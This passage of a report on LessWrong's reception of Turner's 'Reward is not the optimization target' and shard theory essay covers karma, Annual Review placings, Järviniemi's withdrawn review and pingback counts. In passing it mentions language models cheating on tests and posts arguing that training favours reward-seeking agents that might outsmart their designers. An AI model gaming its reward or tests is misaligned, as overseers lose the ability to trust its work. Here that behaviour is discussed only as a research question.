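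The gap is narrower on the Alignment Forum, where the shard theory essay received more than three-quarters of the reward essay's score. This is a little surprising, because the forum's members work on alignment or follow it closely and might be expected to be harder on a theory that Ngo, among others, said was not a theory. They wrote far fewer comments on the shard theory essay, though. Comments measure dispute as well as interest, and those under the reward essay include Christiano's long exchange with Turner. Readers may have found less to attack in the shard theory essay, since its critics' main complaint was that it was vague or already known.

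An early lead can also grow because LessWrong shows posts with more karma more prominently, which brings them more readers, who vote and link to them. These figures don't isolate how much early votes affected what people later believed. To measure that, the site would have had to give randomly chosen posts an extra vote on their first day, then track the posts and their readers' opinions. Other differences between the essays could also have produced the gap, such as one having a title that states its thesis.

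### Places in the Annual Review

The Annual Review gives a better idea of what people thought after they had time to reflect. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which LessWrong published in February 2024, 579 posts from 2022 entered the first round. Of these, 363 got the two votes needed to be eligible for a review, and 168 got the review needed to enter the final vote. 161 finished with a positive total. The published list numbers posts from 0, so the places given below are one higher than the printed numbers. The reward essay, printed as number 4, placed fifth.

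| Place | Post | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reward is not the optimization target | The reward essay |
| 13 | Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems | Turner's case against splitting alignment in two |
| 39 | Models Don't "Get Reward" | Ringer's restatement of the reward essay |
| 44 | Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment | Turner and Pope's case for studying how people get their values |
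| 49 | The shard theory of human values | The shard theory essay |
| 117 | Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem | Soares's reply to the diamond plan |
| 146 | Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome | Turner's argument about what genes can specify |

The shard theory essay placed 49th, within the top 1% of the year's posts and just inside the 50 that LessWrong gave special display and a page of their own.

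Turner's posts about reward and goals did better in this vote than his posts about people. The essay on inner and outer alignment had 136 karma in November 2025, about half the shard theory essay's score, but finished 36 places above it. *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* had 213 karma and came 44th. Readers who upvoted the positive theory in 2022 seem to have been less willing, a year or more later, to call it one of the most important things they had read. They seem to have given their stronger votes to Turner's criticisms of the usual way of thinking.

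A post's score in the review depended on how strongly people voted as well as how many voted. A vote could mean roughly that a post was "good", worth 1 point, "important", worth 4, or "extremely important", worth 9, and users could also vote against a post. Five votes of "extremely important" therefore outweighed 40 votes of "good", by 45 points to 40. The reward essay could have placed fifth because a minority of voters thought it had changed how they saw the subject, so its place doesn't show that most voters admired it.

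The vote also doesn't show that voters agreed with Turner's post. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* came first, and Turner has said he felt he had to call out what he took to be its argument about reward. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky came third. Cotra's essay on the model Alex, which gives one of the best-known arguments that training will lead a model to pursue high ratings, came 10th. Some voters may have picked sides, but Turner and the people he disagreed with all finished in the top ten, and all four posts can reasonably be called important.

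Soares's criticism came 117th, while Turner's diamond plan, which it criticizes, isn't on the list. Voters may have preferred the criticism, or the plan may never have reached the final vote because nobody reviewed it. Chan's summary of shard theory in nine theses is also missing.

### A review withdrawn and restored

In his review of the reward essay, Olli Järviniemi wrote that he had first learned about the inner alignment problem from *Risks from Learned Optimization* and popular accounts of it. He could repeat the terms, but he was confused. Some months later he read Turner's essay and "then it clicked". He gives part of the credit to what Turner left out, since newcomers to the 2019 paper have to keep track of four new terms. He finds that a bit overwhelming even when Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, explains it. He also liked the bluntness of the passage that replaces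 "reward" with "cognition-updater". He wrote that he had made the mistake Turner describes himself, though it would be easy to say that surely nobody makes it.

One of the 2019 paper's coauthors questioned the essay's originality, commenting under it that its basic conceptual point seemed to be entirely contained in their paper and asking Turner to say briefly what was different. The coauthor acknowledged that the paper might not have communicated everything they had in mind, because people who had read it sometimes still took certain wireheading scenarios seriously. Turner answered that the improbability of wireheading was only half of his point. Järviniemi's experience fits what both of them said, since much of the idea was in the paper but a careful reader had failed to get it from there.

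Järviniemi sympathized with the complaint that Turner goes a bit too far, and with the view that there are arguments for taking reward maximization seriously as a hypothesis. He thought Turner had refuted the belief that reward is the target by definition or by design, which he considered a highly non-trivial claim that needs an argument. He was also bothered that "maximizing reward" has no single meaning. He accepted the rule of thumb that trained models get high reward as a first approximation, but thought one can describe current models better by considering what the updates did to them. He ranked the essay among the top posts of the year and said there were few he referred to as often.

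Järviniemi called the essay's title a "sazen". The word comes from "Sazen", another LessWrong post of 2022, which came 11th in the same vote. It means a phrase that sums up an idea well for people who already understand it but doesn't explain it to anyone else. "Reward is not the optimization target" reminds Järviniemi of a whole argument about what an update does to a network, but someone who has seen only the title could take it to mean that trained agents never pursue reward, or that a language model won't cheat on its tests. He thought "inner alignment" had the same defect. He privately preferred "reward is a cognition-modifier, not terminal-goal", which is more exact but much harder to remember.

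He had also wondered while rereading the essay why Turner was "meandering around instead of just saying the Thing", but then thought that the thing is hard to say. He admitted that he didn't know how to say it better. Turner replied that he shared much of this perspective.

Järviniemi later retracted the review. When Turner asked why, he said that he was insecure about not knowing the details of the reinforcement learning algorithms people actually use, and that he had been conforming to people who disagree with Turner on related topics. Neither reason is an argument against the essay, and he came to think that the retraction had been an overreaction and probably a mistake. He still believed many of the basic points were true and had been good to say out loud, so he restored the review.

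He also added a warning to casual readers that reward-seeking behavior is compatible with the essay and, in his view, very likely, though he is unsure how strategic it will become. The warning must date from 2025 or later, because it mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before that, his review had the same problem as the essay's title, since only people who already understood the point could be relied on to read it correctly.

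A single case can't show how often social pressure leads people to change an endorsement, but few people explain such changes publicly, and one who did gave that reason. The pressure was also against Turner, even though his essay placed high in the vote. Someone who saw the page while the review was retracted would have concluded that Järviniemi had found a flaw in the essay.

### Turner's own verdict

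Turner reviewed the reward essay for the same Annual Review and called it the most important post he wrote in 2022. That puts it above the shard theory essay, which he published six weeks later and had meant to build a research program on. He described the reward essay as a tool he uses all the time and hoped readers would "see" its lesson everywhere in alignment. His examples were supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples without reward, and reward overoptimization, where optimizing an imperfect reward too hard makes the results worse.

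His main regret was getting carried away with in-group terminology and linguistic conventions, which he thought had limited the essay's reach. This partly matches Järviniemi's view that the essay was roundabout, but they disagree on whether it could have been written more plainly. Ringer's restatement, which spends most of its length on dogs and biscuits, is some evidence that it could. It had 353 karma in August 2026, more than the shard theory essay.

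Turner also thought the mistake was still common at the beginning of 2024, and said that in his experience nobody else points it out if he doesn't. If he is right, the essay's fifth place in the review meant less than it seemed to, because the people who had voted for it were leaving him to defend it. But he had a stake in the essay, and people tend to notice the arguments they have to make themselves more than the ones others make for them. Järviniemi, for example, defended the main point in the same set of reviews.

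### Links by year

Links are a longer-lasting sign of use than votes, because a writer has to remember an old post to link to it from a new one. An August 2026 copy of *Reward is not the optimization target* lists 246 dated pingbacks, the newest from July 8, 2026. The tally by year below was compiled for this report.

| Date of the linking text | From posts | From comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
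| Before the essay | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2022, after the essay | 36 | 31 | 67 |
| 2023 | 41 | 53 | 94 |
| 2024 | 13 | 21 | 34 |
| 2025 | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| 2026, to July 8 | 13 | 2 | 15 |

The essay picked up about 13 links a month in the rest of 2022, about 8 a month in 2023, and between two and three a month since then. That steady rate is notable because most forum posts are forgotten within weeks. LessWrong featured the top 50 posts in early 2024, but this doesn't seem to have revived the linking, which fell by almost two-thirds that year.

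The 246 entries overstate how many separate pieces of writing cite the essay. Some posts appear once for each forum, and one LessWrong open thread appears three times. Removing the repeats leaves 99 different posts written after the essay, of which 30 date from 2022, 31 from 2023, 12 from 2024, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. By that count, posts cited the essay at a somewhat higher rate in the first half of 2026 than at any time since 2023.

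Comments, by contrast, fell from more than half of the links in 2023 to two of the fifteen in 2026. People may have stopped arguing about the essay in passing and now cite it as background when they write about reward seeking. Or commenters may now write the phrase without a link, which leaves no pingback. The list isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The December 2023 count of 62 shouldn't be compared with the 246, because it seems to follow a different rule. The August 2026 list has 66 different LessWrong posts from before that count, which is close to 62, so whoever made the count probably left out comments and the other forum. Counted that way, the essay had about 106 links by the summer of 2026, so it had gained about 40 in two and a half years rather than quadrupling its total.

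Authors also cite themselves. Turner wrote or co-wrote at least 14 of the 99 posts, including at least 8 of the 30 from 2022. Six of the seven older entries are his earlier posts, mostly on power-seeking. Another 13 links come from comments on the page where he posts short notes, and he presumably wrote many of those. A researcher who writes a lot and builds on his previous work will accumulate many links even if nobody else cites him.

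Even without Turner's own posts, 2022 has many links, and few of the later links come from him. The subject of the linking posts changes over time. Eleven entries come from posts with "shard theory" in the title or from comments on them, and the last of these dates from March 1, 2023. Four of the fifteen entries from 2026 have "reward" in the title, including Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* and the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*. Early on, people often linked to the reward essay when discussing shard theory. Later they linked to it in the dispute about cheating language models, while the shard theory essay was not taken up in a second debate.

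### What the linking posts think of it

A link can mean that the writer agrees with Turner, disagrees with him, or only thought of the title. The writer's attitude is clear enough to classify in fourteen of the linking posts, based on each post's whole argument rather than the sentence containing the link.

Four of them mostly agree with Turner's claims: Ringer's restatement, *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* and *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*. The last has a title that sounds like a rebuttal, but it calls Turner's claims "true and important" before narrowing them.

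Five others argue that training favors, or may well favor, agents that pursue reward. They are Chan's nine theses, Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, *Fitness-Seekers*, *Physics of RL* and the September 2022 rebuttal with a score of minus 2. In *reward is the optimization target*, Carn turned Turner's evolution analogy into a warning that an AI could outsmart its designers as people have "outsmarted" evolution. Carn added that explaining why this happens does not change the fact that it does.

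The score of minus 2 is not good evidence that the forum rejected the rebuttal's thesis. The rebuttal seems to have been Carn's first post on LessWrong, and voters may have marked it down for its argument or style. The same voters put Cotra in the top ten for a much more careful case that points in a similar direction. The other four disagree with Turner mostly about how likely reward is to become an agent's target, so "dispute" is a loose word for them.

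The remaining five mention the essay without taking a position on it. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), Miller links to both essays but criticizes shard theory. The other four are a weekly digest of forum posts, the announcement of the review phase, a list of much-linked posts by number of pingbacks, and *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, in which the essay came fifth.

Three of the five disputing posts date from December 2025 or later, and three of the four that agree date from before June 2023. This may reflect a real shift in opinion, since the evidence from o3 and other models appeared in between. But the fourteen posts that state their views clearly are not a random sample of the 99, so percentages calculated from them would be unreliable.

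Comments are harder to sort. One commenter who links to the essay rejects the question of whether reward is the optimization target, comparing it to asking whether the standard training procedure for neural networks converges. The commenter says the answer depends on several factors and isn't best thought of as yes or no. For agents that plan by optimizing a reward function, the commenter thinks it is fine to say that reward is the target, and adds that perhaps the field of reinforcement learning is right and Turner is wrong. A tally could count this comment as a link and as a disagreement, but it wouldn't show that the objection is to the slogan.

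Turner also thinks many readers accept that a trained system's goals can differ from its training objective, but haven't revised their other beliefs about AI to match. When he points out a belief that conflicts with this idea, they can cite the idea and say that they don't hold the mistaken view in general. Readers like that might upvote his essay, vote for it in the review and link to it when the subject comes up.
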